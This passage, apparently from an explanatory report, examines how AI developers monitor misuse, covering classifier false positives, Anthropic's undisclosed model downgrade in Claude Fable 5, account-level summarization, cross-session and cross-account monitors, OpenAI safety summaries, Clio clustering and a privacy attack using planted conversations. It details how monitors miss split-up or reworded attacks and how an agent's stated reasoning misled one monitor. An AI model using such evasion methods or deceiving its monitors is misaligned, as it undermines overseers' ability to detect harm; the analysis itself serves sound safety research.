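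The example also assumes too low an error rate for the second check, because the harmless messages that reach it are the ones the first check mistook for harmful. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary coding prompts but 14 percent of legitimate security questions. If the second check wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless messages it received, about 140,000 harmless messages would still be flagged. Fewer than one flag in 150 would be correct, and the company would need nearly 800 reviewers.

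Precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the checks. If 100,000 of the billion messages were harmful, as might happen with spam, the original two checks would flag about 90,000 harmful messages and 10,000 harmless ones. Nine in ten flagged messages would then be harmful, compared with one in twelve for the rare harm. A developer could reasonably let software act alone against the spam but require a human decision for the rare harm, at least before closing an account.

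There are too many blocked answers for people to confirm each block. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05 percent, a billion queries would produce 500,000 refusals, which would keep about 2,800 reviewers busy for a day. By the time they finished, most of the affected users would have rephrased the question or gone elsewhere.

### What a flag triggers

The consequence of a flag depends on which check raised it. In Anthropic's two-stage system, a flag from the probe only triggers the second classifier. The system refuses the query if the combined score from the two is high enough.

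A false positive can do more harm when the model is working as an agent. A programmer, for example, could lose an afternoon's work rather than a single answer in a chat. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. It expected this to include long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A flag can also matter after the conversation has ended. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations before it warns a user or closes an account, so a message that had no visible consequence may count as part of a pattern. In one safeguards plan, Anthropic pairs classifiers that block answers in real time with more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempts to get around the safeguards. The plan also exempts some users from the real-time restrictions. Any oversight of those users has to come from elsewhere,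 such as the checks Anthropic made before granting the exemption.

Since blocking an answer doesn't wait for an employee, the software's decision is probably final for most users, unless they complain.

### The silent downgrades of Claude Fable 5

Users can only complain about a decision if they know about it. Whether to tell them became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the model's 319-page system card disclosed an unusual safeguard. A less capable model would answer requests for help with certain kinds of advanced AI development, and users would not be told.

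Some researchers objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a laboratory worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else have it. Others objected to the secrecy.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy the day after the release. It said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

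The secrecy had some practical use, since no published system stops every determined attacker and a visible switch gives attackers a little more to learn from. But it also hid every false positive. A researcher who received a poor answer would have blamed the model or the wording of the question, and might have published a comparison of AI systems without knowing they had tested the wrong one. The secrecy would also have hurt Anthropic, because user complaints are one of the few ways a company can discover that a classifier has flagged harmless work.

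Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which it said left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. It defended the restriction by saying that its terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to build competing AI systems, and that it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States, for example by optimizing their chips. The first reason is commercial. The same classifier software can protect the public from a weapon or a company from its competitors, and before the change a user of Fable 5 could not have told that it had been used for either purpose.

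## Reviewing a whole account by summarizing summaries

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm. Even an excellent classifier cannot distinguish between the two from that interaction alone. It would also need data on the account's other activity.

Developers can review an account's history by calculating its violation rate, the share of its interactions that a classifier has marked as harmful. But a click farm could send 400 requests that all look innocent, and its violation rate would be zero. The classifier's score for each request leaves out the details that would reveal the pattern, such as which pages the user visited.

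Hierarchical summarization, which Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025, keeps more of those details by summarizing each interaction and then summarizing the summaries. Anthropic used the method to monitor Claude's computer-use feature, which launched in October 2024. Anthropic also used system prompts and classifiers against the harms it expected, such as the automated creation of social media accounts, and used the summaries to look for harms it had not expected.

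### From one interaction to a decision about the account

In the first step, a model reads the whole interaction, including any images, and fills in a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret because an attacker who knew them could write requests to mislead the summarizer.

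*Hodoscope* (2026), which describes a different system that monitors AI agents for misbehavior, includes an example of a summarization prompt. For each action, the model must write two lines of about ten words each, the first describing what the agent did and the second giving the likely reason. If the action failed, the summary must say so. The model must use generic phrases and leave out the content of any successful output, such as lines of code or search results, so that the same action in two different projects produces nearly the same summary.

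This makes actions easy to compare, but an agent that read a file of passwords and one that read a harmless file might get the same description. Anthropic's summaries are longer and should preserve more, but a summarizer that reduces 100,000 tokens to 300 still has to leave out almost everything.

In the second step, a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. The usage summary describes the different ways the account has used Claude and analyzes the potential harms. It also cites representative interactions so that a reviewer can check the model's conclusions against the originals.

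The model also assigns the account to a harm tier. Anthropic's staff define the tiers in the instructions and give examples of harmful behavior for each. The company uses the tiers to choose which accounts people should review. The staff who write the definitions therefore influence which accounts get reviewed, much as the people who write a classifier's rules influence which messages it flags.

A member of the Safeguards team then reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it suggests a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the account's other interactions. Anthropic warns or bans the user only if the reviewer confirms the violation. The summaries can reveal as much about a user as the original interactions, so Anthropic applies the same access restrictions to both.

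### A click farm with 400 requests

Suppose that an account sends 400 requests in a week, and that each interaction contains 5,000 tokens, most of them from screenshots. Together they contain 2 million tokens. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, puts the limit on what leading models can read at once at between 1 and 10 million tokens, with Google's Gemini 3 models at 1 million. Many models would therefore be unable to read this account's week in one go. If each summary has 250 tokens, the summaries come to

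400 × 250 = 100,000 tokens,

which fits easily.

The second layer of summaries mainly helps the human reviewer. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for the originals, about five hours for the 400 summaries, and about two minutes for a 600-token usage summary.

That usage summary might show that 370 of the 400 requests were to click on advertisements on 90 unrelated websites, and that the user never asked whether a page worked properly. A software tester would probably return to the same few sites and ask about faults. The model might therefore assign the account to a tier for fraud and cite five of the clicks as examples.

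The five examples can't confirm the summary, because the model chose them to illustrate its own conclusion. If the summary exaggerated and only half of the requests clicked on advertisements, the model could still have found five good examples. A reviewer who also opens ten interactions at random should expect about nine advertising clicks if the summary is right and five if the true share is half. The chance of seeing nine or more in the second case is only about 1 percent.

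A small random sample can therefore expose a summary that is badly wrong about the general pattern, but it's much worse at finding a single dangerous request. If only one of the account's 400 interactions contained such a request, a random sample of ten would include it only 2.5 percent of the time.

Reading all fifteen originals in full would take almost four hours. Reviewers presumably skim, but Anthropic still could not review every account this way, so it has to use the tiers to choose which accounts warrant it.

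### How accurate the summaries are

Members of the Safeguards team checked the interaction summaries against the originals, using both real customers' requests and tests in which staff played the attacker. They rated each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (nothing invented) and completeness (nothing important left out). They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98 percent complete enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the summaries. Newer models probably write better ones, but they also carry out longer and more complicated tasks.

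At those rates, about 16 of the click farm's 400 summaries would contain serious inaccuracies, and about eight would leave out something important. These errors would hardly matter, because the pattern appears in hundreds of other summaries. They matter more when the evidence consists of a few interactions. If a case depends on five interactions, and each summary has a 98 percent chance of including everything important, the chance that all five do is 0.98^5, or about 90 percent. The true figure could be lower, because a user who is hiding something may write requests that are harder to summarize.

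Errors in the first layer also carry over into the second. The model that writes the usage summary receives only the interaction summaries, so it can't restore details they left out. It may also repeat an invented detail, which a reviewer will discover only by opening the original interaction.

Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences about what a user is doing. They call the summaries "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but give no percentage comparable to the 96 and 98. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgments and adjusted the instructions to improve the results, but they did not publish either number.

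Even the recall figure might have been too high. Reviewers read the usage summary first and opened the original conversations only if they agreed that the summary suggested a violation. If a summary had left out the harmful part, the reviewer would probably have judged the account harmless, and this would have counted as a correct result. The procedure is therefore much better at catching false positives than false negatives. To find the missed cases, staff would have to read original conversations from accounts whose summaries looked harmless.

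### Harms that nobody had listed

The monitoring model could flag the attempts to buy ingredients for explosives because it was instructed to report obviously harmful use, even if that use wasn't in Anthropic's description of potential harms. A conventional classifier learns from examples of known harms, so its developers usually have to think of a harm before the classifier can detect it.

This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and nobody can count the unexpected harms the model failed to notice. The worst behavior the Safeguards team reported from users other than the company's known testers was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Either there was little serious misuse of the feature at the time, or the monitor missed it.

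Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* by writing the harmful tasks themselves. They gave nine models 52 tasks, such as disabling a firewall or stealing passwords, on an isolated computer while other models monitored them. The monitors caught 77 percent of the tasks on average. Hierarchical summarization improved the monitors' performance by up to 13 percent, and the stronger of two monitoring models gained more.

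The 77 percent figure, which Tian and colleagues call "accuracy", is actually recall because it covers only harmful tasks. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent, so the test doesn't show whether summarization also increased false alarms. With only 52 tasks, even the largest improvement represents at most about seven more tasks caught.

The same monitors did better on ordinary harmful requests, such as a request to write fake news. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor, recall averaged about 94 percent on these requests and 77 percent on the computer tasks. An agent typically answers an ordinary request in one self-contained response, whereas a computer task takes many small steps whose purpose is less clear.

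Access to the agent's stated purpose usually helped the monitors, but it could also mislead them. In one task, the agent had to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. A monitor flagged the task when it received only the agent's commands, but classified it as a legitimate stress test when it also received the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's interaction summaries include the user's apparent intent, so a wrong guess about intent in the first layer could make a harmful account look harmless in the second.

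### Harm spread over many requests

Unlike a click farm, which repeats one action, some users split a harmful project into different requests that each look innocent, so a monitor has to connect the requests to detect the project. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an account's history helps. It used the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

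A small classifier trained on such split-up tasks reached an AUC of 0.76 on single requests. Each model then judged up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together, saved from as many as 400. This raised the small classifier's AUC only to 0.79, but raised that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Saving a user's latest requests instead worked badly when the user added many harmless ones, because these pushed the harmful requests out of the list. Saving the most suspicious requests worked better, though a large number of harmless requests still led to many more false positives.

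This approach keeps the full text of a few messages and discards the rest, whereas Anthropic's summaries keep a little of everything. Selection would probably fail to catch a click farm, because no single request is suspicious enough to select. But if three requests out of 400 contain unusual technical details, selection may preserve those details when a summary would lose them.

As models become able to read longer texts, a developer could avoid compression and give the model the full history. Azarafrooz tested this with Claude models on two sets of 54 scenarios. In one set, each attack was mixed in with much other traffic. In the other, the attacks had softer wording, so more of the evidence appeared only when sessions were read together. The model that read everything had about half as much recall on the second set as on the first, even though the histories were well within its length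 limit. A version that read only the 50 most telling fragments held up better. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the sets were small and only 12 scenarios were undetectable from single sessions, but a model can evidently fail to connect evidence across sessions even when it has all of the text.

Any selection or summary must discard material before the developer knows what the user will do next. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) regard this as the main weakness of compression. For example, a copy of a login page may look like ordinary web design until the same user drafts an email asking someone to reset their password.

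Isak and Dressman's alternative is a running inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. A model checks which of these each session has produced, and the system adds them permanently to the user's inventory. Once the inventory contains enough components of one attack, the system flags the user. Isak and Dressman compared this method with two other detectors on 336 scenarios.

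| What the detector judges | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| The user's inventory of components | about 95% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from reviewing more than a single session. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, in which the inventory caught 126 attacks and the 20-message selection caught 121. A difference of five attacks is too small to establish that the inventory is better.

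The high precision also depends on half of the test cases being attacks. By the same calculation, the inventory wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless histories, or 3.6 percent. Among a million accounts with 100 attackers, those rates would produce 75 correct flags and about 36,000 false ones. Real accounts might produce fewer false flags, because some of the harmless cases in the test were failed attacks, which are harder to dismiss than ordinary use.

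In a second test, Isak and Dressman repeated one suspicious session up to 25 times to see whether it would crowd out the rest of the evidence. The share of attacks caught fell from 59 to 43 percent for the selection and from 73 to 66 percent for the inventory, but the results in between were erratic. With 15 copies, the selection caught 71 percent and the inventory 62 percent.

An inventory also contains only the components that experts have listed, whereas Anthropic's instructions allowed for harms the company hadn't thought of. A developer could use inventories for the attacks it understands well and open-ended summaries for everything else.

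Neither method necessarily detects harm in time to prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 agent sessions. When users had split harmful tasks into steps, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 at recognizing harmful sessions. But all the monitors did poorly when they had to raise their first flag after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when the agent achieved the user's goal.

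In one of those sessions, the agent agreed to send a fraudulent email at message 25 and passed on stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late for the victim. A usage summary has the same limitation because it describes past interactions. It can't recover the data, though it can justify a ban and prevent the next theft.

### Activity split across accounts

All of these methods depend on the developer knowing which requests come from the same person. Someone who opens ten accounts and uses each for one part of a project will leave ten summaries of small, ordinary jobs. Conversely, a company's account may pass on requests from thousands of people. Its summary may then describe a pattern that no individual user followed, and banning the account would punish all its users for what a few had done.

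*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to solve the first problem by pooling evidence across accounts. A monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model judges the most suspicious requests together. The monitoring noticeably delays only about 1 percent of requests.

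The researchers tested the monitor by hiding simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught between 81 and 87 percent of the attacks, depending on its settings, while a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75 percent. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the first monitor caught 65.8 percent and the second caught 55 percent. In that comparison, both monitors wrongly refused 1.47 percent of the harmless conversations.

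Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that the advantage of pooling shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each cyberattack. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a newer model might do better. Anthropic's Clio gives a wider view by grouping similar conversations from many users.

A developer can also try to work out which accounts belong together. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details or device characteristics, which are harder to change than an account name. When OpenAI bans someone for a serious violation, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If two accounts are linked by mistake, an innocent person could then lose access because of what somebody else wrote.

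### OpenAI's notes on earlier conversations

OpenAI also has a model summarize a user's earlier conversations, but it gives the summaries to ChatGPT itself. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these "safety summaries" as short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user says on Monday that they want to hurt a neighbor, and on Thursday asks an ordinary-sounding question about the neighbor's routine, the note could lead ChatGPT to refuse to give details or try to calm the situation.

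In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the changes improved the rate of safe responses by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still gave unsafe responses. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

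A factual error in a safety summary has a smaller consequence than one in a report that might lead to a ban. ChatGPT may become too cautious with the user for a while. But a safety summary can change ChatGPT's next answer without anyone checking it first, whereas Anthropic's procedure requires a person to compare the summary with the originals before anything happens to the account. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a safeguard called safety context, which also combines signals from several conversations. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

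OpenAI hasn't explained whether the staff who review flagged accounts read the earlier conversations themselves or a model's summary of them. Staff could hardly read everything in an account with hundreds of long conversations.

### Reading the summary before the evidence

Anthropic's reviewers read the model's interpretation before the interactions themselves. When they open one in which Claude clicks on an advertisement, they have already read that the account may be involved in fraud, so an ambiguous click may look more suspicious than it otherwise would. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestions, which is known as automation bias. The random sample provides some protection because the model did not select those interactions, but reviewers still interpret them with the model's explanation in mind.

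A reviewer could open the random sample first, write down what the account seems to be doing, and only then read the summary. This would take more time, because reviewers would have to open interactions even from accounts they could have dismissed from the summary alone. A company could try this on a small share of cases and have other reviewers judge the same accounts after reading the summary first. If the two groups often disagreed, the order of reading would be affecting who gets banned. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a comparison.

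## Finding patterns across many accounts by clustering

To find a spam operation that spreads its work over 300 accounts, an analyst has to compare conversations across accounts, because reviewing one account at a time will not expose it. The analyst usually doesn't know in advance what the conversations have in common.

Anthropic built Clio for this kind of comparison and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio summarizes each conversation in a sample, groups summaries with similar meanings, and names each group. Staff then browse the names, which can reveal a harm that nobody has described beforehand if it is common enough to form a group.

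### From a conversation to a dot on a map

Suppose the owner of a small firm in Leeds asks Claude for forty search keywords to help people who want a garden shed find the firm's website. The owner gives the firm's name and address and complains about a competitor.

Clio usually starts from a random sample of conversations. Staff can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it concerns American politics.

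The next step is to extract facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Ordinary software computes some, such as the number of turns. A model supplies others by answering a fixed question, such as what the user asked for. In the 2024 version, that model was Claude 3 Haiku. Its instructions, which Anthropic published, were to answer in at most two sentences, leave out all proper nouns, and "assume neither good nor bad faith". For the shed seller, it might leave out the firm's name, the address and the complaint, and write only that the user wanted search keywords for a website selling garden buildings.

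Another model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that serve as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby coordinates even if they share few words, so a request for "search terms for an outdoor storage shop" would be close to the shed seller's. Because Clio embeds the summary, similarity depends on the question the summary answers. If the staff had asked about the user's prompting style, the shed seller's summary might have been close to those of people who write in numbered lists.

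Clio then groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. Staff choose the number of clusters, *k*, which can run to many thousands. The algorithm places *k* centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In this way it tries to minimize

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation *i* and c(xᵢ) is the center nearest to it. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, however badly it fits. Anthropic found that types of conversation shade into one another, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

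A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of at most ten words. The shed seller's cluster might be called "Generate search keywords for home and garden retailers".

Thousands of cluster names are still too many to browse, so Claude groups the clusters into broader categories, then groups those into even broader ones. In Anthropic's cost example, 1,000 clusters form 100 categories, which form ten broader ones. The shed seller's cluster might go under website optimization, within the broader category of digital marketing.

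Finally, Clio draws the clusters on a two-dimensional map. An analyst can zoom in or color the map by another facet, such as language or growth rate, and might notice that the keyword cluster has tripled in a week. The shed seller's conversation is one of several hundred represented by a single dot, and no employee has read any of them.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs Clio in two modes. In the mode for studying how people use Claude, Clio drops every cluster with too few accounts or conversations. A model also rates the privacy of each cluster description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify one person, and a score of 3, which Anthropic accepts, means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. The audit also covers small organizations, so the Leeds firm's name would count as private. Analysts see each cluster's name, description and counts,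 but cannot open the conversations.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off both the minimum cluster sizes and the audit. Only a small number of authorized employees may see the results, which can be traced back to accounts. Anthropic's customer help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls this "a different version of Clio" in its last paragraph, after listing the protections that apply to research.

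The two purposes conflict. If four accounts send nearly identical prompts, describing the group in a published study might reveal who is in it, but an investigator is looking for groups like this. In a safety run, the user's protection therefore depends on who has access, and Anthropic's published privacy tests don't apply.

Safety runs also covered more traffic than the published 2024 research, which used only consumer conversations from the Free and Pro plans. They included some of the traffic that customers sent directly through Anthropic's API. Neither the research nor the safety runs included traffic from trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

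Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that when a research run finds violations, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. Those results don't identify anyone, but the team could presumably follow up with a safety run on the same subject.

### Accuracy, privacy and cost

To test whether the clusters reflect what people talk about, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93 percent in Georgian to 95 percent in English.

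But the researchers had given Clio the list of 20 topics, so the 94 percent measures how well it sorts conversations into known categories. Finding categories that nobody has listed is harder, and it matters most for detecting unexpected misuse. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered technical support.

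Clio also did worse on harmful subjects. In a second set of 19,488 conversations, on topics such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84 percent correctly. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the test, because Claude was evasive when it wrote the harmful examples and some of the 18 categories overlapped. Anthropic may well be right, but Clio's accuracy on real misuse remains uncertain.

Staff checked the separate steps by hand. They read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in long conversations about several subjects. The model tended to keep the most harmful request and drop others, which is better for monitoring than dropping the harmful one. Staff also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster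 didn't clearly belong there.

In the privacy test, about 10 percent of the raw conversations contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5 percent after the first summary, and no cluster description contained any. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations, but a table in its appendix gives 25,000.

The last result is less conclusive than it sounds, because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If the clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in Anthropic's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6 percent. If the sample was actually 25,000 conversations, there would be 250 descriptions and the upper limit would be 1.2 percent. Another limitation is that the judge was a language model, although it had correctly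 classified 98 percent of 1,237 prepared examples.

Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, $45 of it for the individual summaries. Reviewing them by hand at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. At the same price, a service with 500 million conversations a day could cluster all of them for about $244,000 a day. But the estimate assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Summarizing an agent session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents at those prices, roughly fifty times as much as for an ordinary chat.

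### What Anthropic found with it

In September 2024, Anthropic staff using Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them to produce spam, and removed them.

If the topic had been garden sheds, the owner in Leeds would have been in that cluster too. Reading the owner's conversation would not have shown whether the owner was a spammer, because the spammers' conversations also looked innocent. The reviewers had to examine how the accounts behaved. Anthropic decided not to ban anyone automatically for being in a cluster, which matters most in cases like this, where the cluster is the only evidence and some accounts may be there by coincidence.

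Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic removed these accounts because they were coordinated, and said it generally doesn't ban people for a single violation of its rule on explicit content. Clio also surfaced several high-traffic accounts that were reselling access to Claude without permission. Some of these groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but the summaries of their conversations still meant the same thing.

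Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects trouble but does not know what kind. After it launched computer use, it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, then refined its safeguards and acted against some accounts. Before the November 2024 US elections, it had a model select conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, then clustered them. Most of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked further into the suspicious ones, often running Clio again before they opened any conversations.

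Anthropic's rules prohibit ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election activity it removed. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it banned in any of these cases, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be benign, so outsiders cannot calculate the method's precision.

### Checking the classifiers against the clusters

Clio can also show where other monitors go wrong. Anthropic took 500,000 random conversations and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each from 1 (benign) to 5 (in need of immediate review). Anthropic then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that its existing classifiers had flagged.

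The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell exactly together. Squaring it gives about 0.5, so one measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other. Anthropic was mainly interested in the clusters where the two measures diverged.

Clusters with many flags but low ratings pointed to false positives. Anthropic used them to discover that its classifiers were wrongly flagging résumés, Dungeons & Dragons statistics, conversations about choosing profile pictures, and programmers' questions about networks or security.

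Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to false negatives, such as the translations of explicit material. The classifiers had flagged 60 percent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent of those in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These figures don't measure recall, because some of the conversations may have been within the rules.

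The comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct. Anthropic had some grounds for this, because the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with staff members' ratings of the 200 conversations they read. But if the model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, a cluster containing it will look harmless on both measures.

### Why one dangerous conversation can disappear

Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is poorly suited to finding a single extreme case. Suppose one person asks for help with a biological weapon, and k-means groups the request with 499 ordinary questions about microbiology. The model that names the cluster reads 50 of the 500 summaries, so it has a 90 percent chance of not seeing the dangerous one. Even if it sees that summary, its instructions are to describe what most of the summaries share.

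The ratings may not help either. If the dangerous conversation scores 5 and the others score 1, the cluster's average is 1.008. An analyst could search for individual conversations that score 5, but would then be using the model as a classifier, and the clustering would contribute nothing. This all assumes that the sample included the conversation.

For similar reasons, an analyst who finds no cluster of fraud cannot conclude that there was no fraud. The people responsible may have varied their requests, split them between AI companies, or kept their numbers low. Some coordinated activity would probably escape notice, and Anthropic reasonably withholds its values for *k* because an attacker could use them to estimate how much.

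Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns of the opposite error, a tendency for cluster names to exaggerate harm. Claude is instructed to prefer names that describe harmful behavior clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If staff ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation without allowing an answer such as "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to count harms with classifiers that have fixed categories, and to use clusters to learn what each category contains.

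An analyst on a safety run can check an alarming cluster name by opening the conversations. Researchers can't open them, so people have the least opportunity to correct the system's mistakes in the runs with the strongest privacy protection. In one of the 2026 studies, Anthropic discarded the answers to one question because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading clusters.

### Usage studies since 2024

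Anthropic soon used Clio to study which economic tasks people do with Claude, drawing on more than four million conversations (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025). The company also uses Clio's clusters when developing new models. It drew on them for 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of which work Claude Mythos Preview prefers. To make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests, Anthropic looks at the clusters' topics and hires people to write new examples in those areas, according to remarks quoted by the AI blogger Willison.

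In 2026, three outside groups designed their own studies: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude work that affected others or would be hard to undo.

The researchers never saw Claude users' conversations. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic's staff reviewed only the model's descriptions of the clusters, but they read every one before releasing it. They removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the clusters in each study, including descriptions of how users had evaded the safeguards.

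*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, used fixed categories. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. One model removed personal details, and another sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No person read the messages. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's choices with people's on messages from WildChat. They found, for example, that 4.2 percent of the ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming.

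Fixed categories make it easier to compare one month with the next, but they can't reveal a use that nobody thought to list. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a paper by outside researchers with the same main title, applied OpenAI's categories to chats donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers also grouped the chats without preset categories, and uses specific to each country appeared in those groups.

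OpenAI's study wasn't designed to measure misuse. It excluded banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and none of its 24 task categories is for harm. Anyone who read its tables as a full account of ChatGPT use would underestimate the abuse.

Such research may not be anonymous even when no human reads the conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), automated classifiers sorted heavy users' conversations without human review, but the researchers linked the results to each person's survey answers through a user identifier.

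### Informal and formal privacy protection

In research runs, Clio's privacy depends on minimum cluster sizes and on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could defeat these protections. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. Their attacker knew a few facts about the target and planted conversations designed to make the system reveal the target's medical history. In the most successful tests, the attack extracted the medical history from up to 65 percent of the target chats, and its answers were almost always right. The model that audited descriptions for private details missed major leaks.

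Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was practical, and said it was working on better filters. It had separately asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the clusters from the three outside studies. In two weeks, the specialists could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to try this. Anthropic replies in its published threat model that planted conversations would have to be picked by random sampling, and that it reveals the sampling period only afterward. Sampling also protects the target, because the 65 percent applies only to chats in the dataset. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, any given chat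 has a 0.1 percent chance of being included. The attack is therefore a small danger to most individual users at present, but it is good evidence that the models' filters can fail together.

Planted instructions could also help someone get their own harmful requests summarized as harmless, and restricting access to the results would not prevent this.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's obedience. It requires that adding or removing one conversation should barely change the probability of any result. Formally, a procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results *E*,

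Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If δ is zero and ε is 1, including someone's conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Liu and colleagues at Google built such a system. It adds random noise when it places the cluster centers and again when it counts the clusters' sizes and keywords. A model then writes each description from only the common keywords, so an instruction planted in a chat can't reach the model.

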